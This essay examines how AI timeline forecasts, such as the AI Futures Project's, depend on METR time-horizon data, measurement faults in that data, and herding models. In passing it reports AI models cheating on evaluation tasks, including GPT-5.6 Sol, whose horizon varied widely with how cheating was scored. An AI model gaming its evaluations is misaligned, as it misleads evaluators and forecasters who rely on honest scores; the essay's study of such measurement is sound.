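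The simplest form of the uplift method subtracts one from the uplift, or speed-up factor, to get the part that AI adds, and assumes that this part grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The added part must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

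The team found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and they extended this relation to estimate the revenue of a company that had just built an automated coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers, and they expected growth to slow, so their median for current growth was fivefold to sevenfold a year rather than the tenfold Anthropic had sustained.

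Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same answer "independently". They are independent to some extent, because METR's horizon comes from timed tasks, uplift comes largely from surveys of employees, and revenue comes from customers' payments. If customers had lost interest while horizons grew rapidly, the revenue method would have given a much later date than the others.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the full model uses each of the three methods to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires, then finds all three dates from the same projection of effective compute. That projection currently corresponds to 15 ECI points a year. If all three methods put the automated coder 18 months away and growth then fell to ten points a year, all three dates would slip to 27 months, ignoring the effects of AI on its own progress. Growth in compute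 may also drive the horizon, uplift and revenue that the methods rely on.

The uplift estimate also depends on a capability index. In Anthropic's employee surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last figure, was above the long-run trend on the AECI. The team therefore replaced its release date with the date when the trend would have reached its score, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. With Kokotajlo's other figures, a two-month doubling time gives an automated coder in spring 2027, and 3.5 months gives November 2027. He chose five months instead, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who both thought uplift was growing more slowly.

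The three forecasters tried not to look at the resulting dates when choosing their settings. They admit they may still have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift figures. The agreement between methods is some evidence, but weaker evidence than three separate teams arriving at the same date would be.

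### Converting index scores into horizons

The rule that links the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's horizon makes it easy to see one trend twice. Let g be the number of ECI points gained in a year and k the number of points that go with one doubling of the horizon. Then

doublings per year = g / k, and doubling time in months = 12k / g

Epoch AI noted that k was about five when it launched the index. At 15 points a year, that gives one doubling every four months, which is close to METR's recent trend.

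If k is fitted to the same models, the conversion will agree with whatever doubling time METR measured, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Suppose that among those models the index rose by g points a year and the horizon doubled d times a year. The fitted value of k will then be close to g/d, and dividing g by g/d gives back d. If METR had found a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would have doubled about 1.7 times a year, and k would have been about 8.75 points per doubling. Converting 15 points a year with that value would have given a doubling time of seven months again.

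In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting fitted the logarithm of METR's time horizon to AECI values read off a chart that Anthropic had published. For the 50% horizon, the index accounted for more than 99% of the variation. But any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will fit each other closely, even if neither affects the other.

Predicting a model that wasn't used in the fit is a better test. For Claude Mythos Preview, the conversion predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours. METR couldn't check the first figure because its longest task at the time was 30 hours. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's chart later put the 80% horizon at about four hours. The predicted 80% horizon was therefore too high by a little under half a doubling, or about two months of progress. That's quite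 good for a single prediction, and it suggests that the two measures have something in common beyond the passage of time.

Even when a conversion works, it obscures where numbers come from. Todd compared two accounts of Claude Mythos Preview. Outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index, whereas Anthropic's AECI showed about six months of progress in two. A reader pointed out that the outside estimates were conversions of Anthropic's AECI scores. The predicted horizons of 40.3 and 5.5 hours, which Todd cites in rounded form, were also derived from the same AECI score, as was the correction to the uplift trend in the August update. If Anthropic's score for this model was wrong, several estimates that look separate were wrong too.

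The index contains information that METR's chart lacks. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* prefers it as a measure of general ability because its data are much more plentiful and varied. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that the index, METR's 50% horizon and an index of mathematics tests all accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A fourth measure, built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

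Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have focused their training. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the index and the horizon may have accelerated together because they share a measurement fault. The good prediction for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't rule this out, because a shared fault would also help one measure predict the other. At a minimum, someone who cites the index to support METR's faster doubling time is citing a second measure of partly the same skills.

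### Forecasting the horizon itself

Forecasters can most easily justify relying on METR's trend when they are predicting what METR will measure next. Cotra started from METR's chart because it is the best guide to its own next point. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks its panels about METR's horizon. *Superforecasters predicted 3-4h AI* (gentic.news, 2026), which relays a social media post, reports that superforecasters in early May expected the longest 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. They presumably used METR's earlier results.

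METR can change the outcome of forecasts about its time horizons without any change in AI. When it introduced new tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, equivalent to 2.5 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Everyone who had predicted GPT-5's old score exactly would then have been too low. Cotra's median of 24 hours was also above the 16 hours that METR later named as the limit of reliable measurement on those tasks. Errors on such questions will be correlated even if the forecasters reason quite differently, so the correlation is little evidence about whether they are copying one another. The errors are also limited evidence about dates for an automated coder, which depend on what a given horizon means as well as on how fast horizons grow.

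### How much the forecasters still disagree

Kokotajlo has said that he and his co-authors had formed their views, and mostly finished writing *AI 2027*, before METR published its chart in March 2025, so the chart can't have caused those views. It did shape the model they published to support them, and changes in METR's series moved their medians in April 2026. Their original expectation of fast progress is therefore partly separate evidence from METR's trend, while their later revisions depend on it much more. In the latest revision, published in November, the AI Futures Project (2026) argues that an intelligence explosion will probably come in 2027 after all.

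Using the same model hasn't made the three forecasters agree either. These were their August forecasts for the automated coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

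The early dates are only five months apart, but the late ones are spread over 40 years. The forecasters probably based the early dates on current trends continuing and the late dates on something going wrong with them. Halstead, for example, made his forecast wider than the model's because of "unknown unknowns" and because AI that is hard to trust might slow the growth of uplift. Most of the independent judgment is in the late dates, so comparing medians misses much of it.

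Other forecasters use METR's unit but place less weight on its data. *My picture of the present in AI* treats METR's 50% horizon as mostly saturated and expects the 80% figure to depend increasingly on niche tasks with little bearing on automating AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, far above anything METR's trend line would give. This forecast was based partly on two recent models that had done much better than its author expected.

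Some methods don't use the horizon. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reviews several that compare the compute used in AI with that of the human brain. Cotra's 2020 version had a median of 2050. A later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI on research, gave 2040, and with updated data it now gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another method assumes that AI companies' revenue keeps growing 4.1 times a year until it matches the size of the world economy, which gives the end of 2031. Cotra's date and Davidson's original one are much later than the horizon-based dates, but Davidson's updated model and the revenue method come close to them. This supports the view that forecasters converge because the evidence does, although the compute-based models share their main input with the AI Futures Model.

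Other forecasters expect general AI much later. A 2023 survey of AI academics, taken before METR's chart existed, had a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still had a median near 2050 in 2026, when the chart was public.

Nobody could arrive at a 2050 forecast by extending METR's trend line. Even at the old doubling time of 196 days, the 50% horizon would double about 45 times between the end of 2025 and 2050, growing from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to tens of billions of working years. Panel members with medians around 2050 must expect the trend to break, think that success on METR's tasks is weak evidence of general AI, or ignore the chart.

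The academics' errors are therefore less likely to come from METR's tests, so averaging their forecasts with the AI Futures Project's would diversify the average. How much this would improve the average depends on whether the academics have good evidence of their own. The 2023 survey gives some reason to doubt that they do, because their answers changed greatly depending on whether the question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which the milestone would reach a given probability.

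## Faults in the shared measurements

The AI Futures Project, Cotra and Anthropic all start from METR's estimates, so a mistake in METR's data becomes a mistake in all of their forecasts. If METR estimates that a task takes a person 20 hours when it takes 10, any AI system that completes it gets credit for twice as much work as it did. The system's estimated horizon is too long, and a trend line through that horizon is too high or too steep. Neither checking the forecasters' arithmetic nor comparing their forecasts would reveal the mistake.

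### The corrections of January and March 2026

METR changed many of its estimates twice in early 2026, neither time because of new AI systems. In January it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the removed and revised tasks were generally confusing, wrongly scored or easy for an AI to cheat on. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and thought the new set probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

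The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by 34 days. In a projection from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, the change makes the one-month horizon arrive about five and a half months earlier. The essay *METR Time Horizons* treated the faster growth as the most relevant news in the release.

The March correction concerned how METR fits each AI system's success curve, whose steepness is β. Until 3 March, the procedure looked for the curve that maximised

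10 · (fit to the results) − β²

instead of the fit alone. The second term penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow. A strong system succeeds on most of the tasks, and a shallower curve through its results takes longer to fall to 50%, which makes its horizon too long. For weak systems the effect was the reverse. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

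### How a wrong horizon changes a date

Suppose the best AI system has a horizon of 12 hours and the horizon doubles every four months. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings, or 15.2 months. If the horizon is really 20% lower, at 9.6 hours, it takes another log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 doublings, or 1.3 months. An error in the doubling time matters much more. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead of four, the same 3.8 doublings take 26.6 months.

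The mistake that METR fixed in March had raised recent horizons and lowered or barely changed earlier ones, so it affected the trend's slope as well as its level. Suppose the four-month doubling time came from comparing two models released two years apart, so the horizon had doubled six times. If METR then cuts the later horizon by 20% and leaves the earlier one alone, the horizon doubled only 5.7 times, or once every 4.2 months. The forecaster now has a lower starting point and slower growth. If the models were released only one year apart, the same cut would slow the trend more, because the horizon had doubled only three times.

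| Assumption | Months from now to a 167-hour horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12-hour horizon, doubling every four months | 15.2 | – |
| Horizon 20% lower, same doubling time | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| Horizon 20% lower, growth recalculated over two years | 17.4 | 2.2 |
| Horizon 20% lower, growth recalculated over one year | 18.5 | 3.3 |
| 12-hour horizon, doubling every seven months | 26.6 | 11.4 |

METR fits its line through all the models rather than two, so the real effects differ somewhat. But forecasters who use only recent models to capture recent growth are more exposed to errors in measuring those models than forecasters who use the whole series since 2019.

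### Too few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. In the original task set, *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons grew during 2025.

When an AI system completes most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. If that length doubles every four months, the interval spans 15 months of progress. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

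METR tested this sensitivity by leaving out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

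Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon while lowering its 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced these failures with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A forecaster who starts from METR's 50% horizon may therefore expect a milestone too early, while one who starts from the 80% horizon, as the AI Futures Project does, may expect it too late. These errors would partly cancel, although both come from the same data.

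How evaluators score cheating can matter even more. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A forecaster who used the highest figure rather than the lowest would start at least 4.6 doublings further along, which is 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR warned that the figures weren't robust.

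These intervals can make comparisons between models look less certain than they are. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. But both models attempted largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise both estimates. Thomas Kwa, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writes in METR's note on the measure's limits that the uncertainty about the difference between two models is therefore somewhat smaller than the separate intervals suggest. The shared tasks are also why the slope of the trend can be fairly reliable even when the individual horizon estimates are not.

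METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about one working week on the longer tasks METR added in November.

### Human times that nobody measured

METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. Researchers estimated how long the other 26 take. Timing people on more of them would be expensive because METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and METR might not find an experienced programmer willing to do it.

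Where METR had both an estimate and measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. Some tasks rank among the longest only because METR overestimated them, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, seeing how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Depending on the curve, this usually lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, so this is another fault that would make the trend too steep.

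Other faults lower the measured time horizons. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the human completion times are too weak to support the chart at all. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and he calculates that it had about three successful attempts per task in the main set. It also paid testers by the hour, which he argues rewarded them for working slowly. But METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, so the incentives were mixed. If the testers were slow by the same factor on tasks of every length, all the horizons are too long by that factor and the doubling time is unaffected.

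Witkin also worries that AI systems had seen some answers in training. Of the 35 task families he could check, 11 had public solutions. METR's comparison of public and private tasks suggests that this exposure didn't inflate most models' 50% horizons by much, although METR may not count every task with a findable solution as public.

The errors make the doubling time wrong only if they change with task length. Kwa thinks even this would make little difference to the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a range of more than 13 doublings. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that such errors could still distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

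Two Claude models illustrate Cunningham's point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later, which implies a doubling every 3.3 months. If METR's errors on long tasks doubled the later estimate, the real doubling time was 4.6 months. Measurement errors could also make progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, and has asked METR for the data to check.

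Even perfectly measured human times would be an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 2023 versions of GPT-4 had horizons of about 3.5 minutes, so a trend that starts with them includes the easy stretch. But that stretch can't be the main cause of the recent growth, because horizons kept doubling quickly after the best models had passed an hour.

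### Four curves through the same data

Better measurements of past models would still leave open which curve to extend. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a method from educational testing, which treats tasks like exam questions and lets two tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Its author then tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time. All four fitted the data about equally well, but they gave different average dates for the 50% horizon:

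| Shape of growth | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Steady acceleration | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three dates for a one-month horizon are within ten months of each other. For a 125-year horizon, which Lifland thought an automated coder would need, they span 31 months.

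Kwa replied that METR also had results for models back to 2019, and guessed that only a constant doubling time and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole series well. The author added the earlier models and still found little difference between the curves, although the series had a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well.

Forecasters can't determine from METR's results which curve to use. That choice depends on arguments such as the AI Futures Project's case that doubling times will keep getting shorter, and forecasters who accept the same argument share any mistake in it.

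The reanalysis also produced different 80% horizons from METR's. METR's figure was 42 minutes for a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5. The reanalysis gave 110 minutes on a task of typical difficulty for its length, but only about five minutes on a task picked at random, because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that a randomly picked task is the right standard, but his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted noise in the estimated human times as real variation in difficulty.

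According to the post, the choice between a typical and a random task changes timelines by no more than about a year. But in the post's table, the dates move by 20 months if the doubling time is constant. They move by 10 or 11 months if growth accelerates steadily, because shorter doubling times make up the same shortfall faster.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that better statistics can't correct for. A computer can score them, they need little background knowledge, and they don't involve working with other people. When METR applied its method to tasks that require using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Capability indices may have a similar fault. Infobae reports METR's warning that Anthropic's index measures easily checked tasks and might exaggerate real improvement.

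Witkin thinks METR should have led with its results on the messiest half of its tasks, where no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is little evidence of current ability. But the concern behind it still applies, since Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in November, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

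After METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that people can't judge reliability from a 50% success rate (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). He also stressed that METR's chart covers only software, and that the model was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He took the last point from a chart by Naam, so sceptics of the trend share sources too.

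Kwa agrees that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, and he thinks doing so would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite complaint, that a 50% success rate is too high a bar for long tasks because people often fail them too. Extrapolating from the success rates of METR's human testers suggests that they would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks. The post measures the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than those testers, and finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon. But METR considers its testers' failure rates weak evidence, because the testers had little incentive to persist with long tasks.

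AI companies' records of their own work are a more direct test. In September, OpenAI reported that agents had become more successful at its researchers' tasks since January, but that over half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In November, it reported that the success rate of agents working alone had risen from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours between March and October, and had doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

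Naam compares the time horizons at 80% success in the companies' data with those on the benchmarks. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at 16 minutes, after adjusting it upwards for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

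Those benchmark horizons were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. A similar conversion for Claude Mythos Preview was more than a third too high. If Naam's figures are too high by the same proportion, the gaps are 24 and 30.

Part of the remaining gap comes from whose time is counted. METR's testers were skilled but new to each task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the company figures are for people who already know the work, a tenfold difference would shrink the gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

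If the gap between the benchmark and real work is constant, the trend line for real work has the same slope but a lower level. At a four-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap puts real work five doublings, or 20 months, behind the benchmark. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the slope wrong too. Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict.

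OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Using the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two rates for each month gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

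On these figures, Naam is right about 80% success, but at 50% success OpenAI's internal horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% row is weaker evidence than the 50% row because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes.

Both rows also depend on which tasks researchers delegated to the agents, and OpenAI warned that changes in those tasks may account for part of the improvement. If researchers learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, the true growth was slower than measured. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating more higher-level work, and if tasks of the same length became harder, the true growth was faster.

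The *AI 2027* forecasters had expected real work to lag behind benchmarks, as Naam acknowledges. A forecaster can allow for a constant gap by requiring a longer benchmark horizon. With a 33-fold gap, an AI that must handle one month of real work needs a benchmark horizon of almost three years. That is more than the one year Kokotajlo required for an automated coder in April, but far less than Lifland's 125 years.

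A fixed requirement cannot account for a gap that keeps growing. The increase from 16 minutes to 167 hours of real work at 80% success is 9.3 doublings. That would take almost four years if each doubling took five months, and almost 15 years if each took 19 months.

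## Telling herding from agreement on evidence

Forecasters who start from METR's estimates share METR's mistakes even if they have never spoken to each other. They may also take forecasts from one another, and readers can't tell from the published dates which has happened. Four people could all forecast the automated coder for 2029 and have reached that date in four different ways.

Alice extends METR's trend and gets 2029 without knowing anyone else's date, which is independent reasoning from shared evidence. Ben hasn't studied the subject and takes the date from Kokotajlo, whose judgment he trusts, which is deference. Chloe has some evidence for a later date, but so many people have already said 2029 that she thinks their evidence must outweigh hers. If everyone after her reasons the same way, they are in an information cascade. Dan still expects 2035 but publishes 2029 to protect his reputation,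 because he would rather be wrong with others than alone, which is reputational herding.

Economists have the same difficulty with investors. Devenow and Welch (1996) note that herding is hard to define precisely, since many people buying the same popular stock may simply have received the same information. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, forecasters who begin with the same beliefs, see the same public information and report honestly should all give the same forecast.

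The value of an extra forecast depends on how the forecaster made it. A second forecaster like Alice at least confirms that she read the chart correctly, while a second one like Ben only gives Kokotajlo more weight. Chloe and Dan both know something that nobody can learn from their forecasts, and Dan's forecast isn't his own best guess.

### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently introduced the cascade argument. It applies to people who decide in turn and can see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

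Suppose forecasters must say, one after another, whether a milestone will arrive before 2030. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Each forecaster has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, independently of the other clues.

The first forecaster goes with her clue. If the second forecaster's clue points the same way, he gives the same answer. If it points the other way, the two clues cancel out. If he breaks that tie by following his own clue, which is also Banerjee's rule, the first two answers match only when the clues match. After two matching answers, the third forecaster should give the same answer whatever her own clue is, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth forecaster therefore learns nothing about her clue from her answer, so he is in the same position and does the same, as does everyone after him.

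The first two forecasters are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. If they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.09/0.58, or about 16%, and it is still 16% when ten people have given the same answer. An observer who took those ten answers for independent opinions would calculate

0.3¹⁰ / (0.3¹⁰ + 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.02%

and so would underestimate the risk of error by a factor of more than 700.

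If the first two forecasters disagree, their clues cancel and the process starts again with the third. The chance that ten forecasters avoid a cascade is 0.42⁵, or 1.3%. The 16% depends on the rule for ties. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, an undecided person tosses a coin, so the second forecaster sometimes joins the first against his own clue. By their formulas, about 25% of cascades are then wrong.

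Joining the cascade is reasonable for each person, since someone who joins is wrong 16% of the time, compared with 30% for someone who uses only a private clue. But everyone who comes later loses out. If a hundred people pooled their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times, whereas in a cascade the hundredth person knows no more than the third. Banerjee gives an extreme case with two restaurants, where 99 of 100 diners have private reasons to prefer one, but the remaining diner chooses first and all 100 end up in the other. This requires only that people initially thought the worse restaurant very slightly more likely to be good.

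Real people behave similarly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of this research, cites experiments in which professional traders in Chicago followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own information. It also cites a study of patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused those kidneys.

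Cascades also break easily, because they contain so little evidence. In the example, anyone with a clue that points against the crowd should follow it if such clues are right more than about 84% of the time, however large the crowd is. If ten people had agreed independently, the clue would have to be right 99.98% of the time. So a group of AI forecasters that abandons its view after one modest piece of news probably didn't have much evidence for it, but that doesn't show the group was in a cascade. Forecasters who all relied on one chart would also change their minds together when the chart changed.

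The model fits AI forecasting imperfectly because it relies on people giving only a yes or no. If they gave probabilities instead, the first forecaster would say 70% and a second with a matching clue would say 84%. The third would say 93% if her clue also matched and 70% if it didn't, so everyone could work out what her clue was and learning would continue. Publishing the reasons has the same effect. According to the 2021 review, people eventually settle on the right answer in the version of the model where they can see earlier clues as well as earlier choices.

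The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions, the settings behind them and detailed explanations, so a careful reader can usually tell what each forecaster's own judgment contributed. Someone who has only heard that "most people in the field have short timelines" is much closer to Banerjee's diners, who see which restaurant others chose but not the information behind the choice.

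### Forecasting for a reputation

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers with Dan's motive, who copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Copying can be rational for managers who worry about how the labour market judges their ability, but it wastes that information.

The model has two kinds of manager, smart and dumb, and the managers don't know which kind they are. Smart managers get informative clues that tend to agree with each other, while dumb managers get noise. If two managers' clues conflict, at least one manager is probably dumb. A manager who contradicts a colleague therefore damages both their reputations before anyone knows who was right.

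An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive can be. Say half of all forecasters are skilled and receive the same clue, which is right 80% of the time, while the rest are in effect tossing coins. Two of them answer a yes-or-no question one after the other, and observers take both answers at face value. Once the outcome is known, observers will judge the second forecaster as follows:

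| Second forecaster's result | Chance that the second forecaster is skilled |
|---|---|
| Right, along with the first | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, along with the first | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

A second forecaster whose clue contradicts the first answer has an even chance of being right, whichever answer they give. Repeating the first answer gives them an expected reputation of 56%, while honestly reporting their own clue gives 33%. Observers who understood this would stop giving credit for agreement, but the second forecaster's information would already be lost.

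Scharfstein and Stein thought the result depended on skilled people making correlated errors. In a 2000 comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this is necessary only in a special case. If opinion already leans towards one answer, a forecaster can gain by following it even when everyone's clues are independent. Skilled AI forecasters share a clue, METR's chart, so the original version may describe them well enough. A forecaster who follows the chart and turns out wrong will be wrong along with other skilled forecasters.

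In their 2006 paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen found that a reputational pull towards the accepted view doesn't even require a second forecaster to copy. An honest forecast is a weighted average of what everyone believed beforehand, μ, and the forecaster's private evidence, s:

honest forecast = w·s + (1 − w)·μ

The weight w on the private evidence is larger when that evidence is more precise. If the accepted date is 2040, the private evidence points to 2030 and w is one half, the honest forecast is 2035. Skilled people's evidence tends to be closer to the truth, so the forecaster wants observers to think their evidence pointed close to the eventual outcome. Their best guess at that outcome is 2035, and someone whose evidence pointed to 2035 would honestly forecast mid-2037. The forecaster is therefore tempted to say mid-2037 instead of 2035.

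Shifting a forecast towards the accepted view doesn't fool observers who expect it. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that, in equilibrium, forecasts are vaguer than honest ones but aren't shifted towards that view.

Their other model gives the opposite result. In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins, someone who predicts a date near the accepted one would share the prize with many others if it proved right, while someone who predicts a date further away would have few rivals. Forecasters therefore give their private evidence too much weight, and the person with an honest forecast of 2035 might publish 2033. This competition makes forecasts look more independent than the evidence behind them.

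AI forecasters may have incentives both to stand out and to stay close to the consensus. A very early date attracts attention, and an author whose early date comes true will be famous for it. But someone who works with other forecasters every day may not want to be the only one who misread the chart. Neither model helps much in deciding which incentive is stronger, though the two predict opposite errors, so a large enough record of forecasts could settle the question.

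### Does seeing other people's answers hurt?

In an experiment published by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in 2011, people answered the same factual questions several times, and some could see the others' answers in between. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) cites it for the finding that seeing others' answers makes answers more positively correlated and can make the crowd less accurate. By the variance formula, averaging removes less error when answers are more positively correlated.

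Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola replied in 2017 with an experiment in which people saw the answers of their contacts in a network and could revise their own. Where everyone had the same number of contacts, the average became more accurate, because people who started close to the truth tended to revise less than people who started far from it. Where one person was at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

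When people move their guesses toward the group's mean, the new mean can be more or less accurate, depending on who moves. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people first guess 95, 105, 130, 140 and 150, for a mean of 124. If all five move halfway to the mean, it stays at 124, so the crowd looks more certain but is no more accurate. The mean improves to 119 if only the three worst guessers move, and worsens to 129 if only the two best do.

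It therefore matters whether the people who know most are the ones who hold firm. Researchers can check this in a laboratory because they know the answers. For AI timelines, nobody yet knows whose original guess was closest, so a narrowing of the range could be any of the three cases.

Davis-Stober and colleagues found that the average of a crowd's judgments almost always has a smaller expected error than the judgment of one member picked at random, even when members are biased and their judgments depend on each other. Doing better than a random member is a weak standard, so this finding is a reason to consult the average instead of one forecaster, but it doesn't justify treating the average as precise.

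### A test for herding

In *Who herds?* (2006), Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati devised a test for herding among stock analysts that allows for shared information. The test compares each forecast with the consensus at the time and with the eventual outcome.

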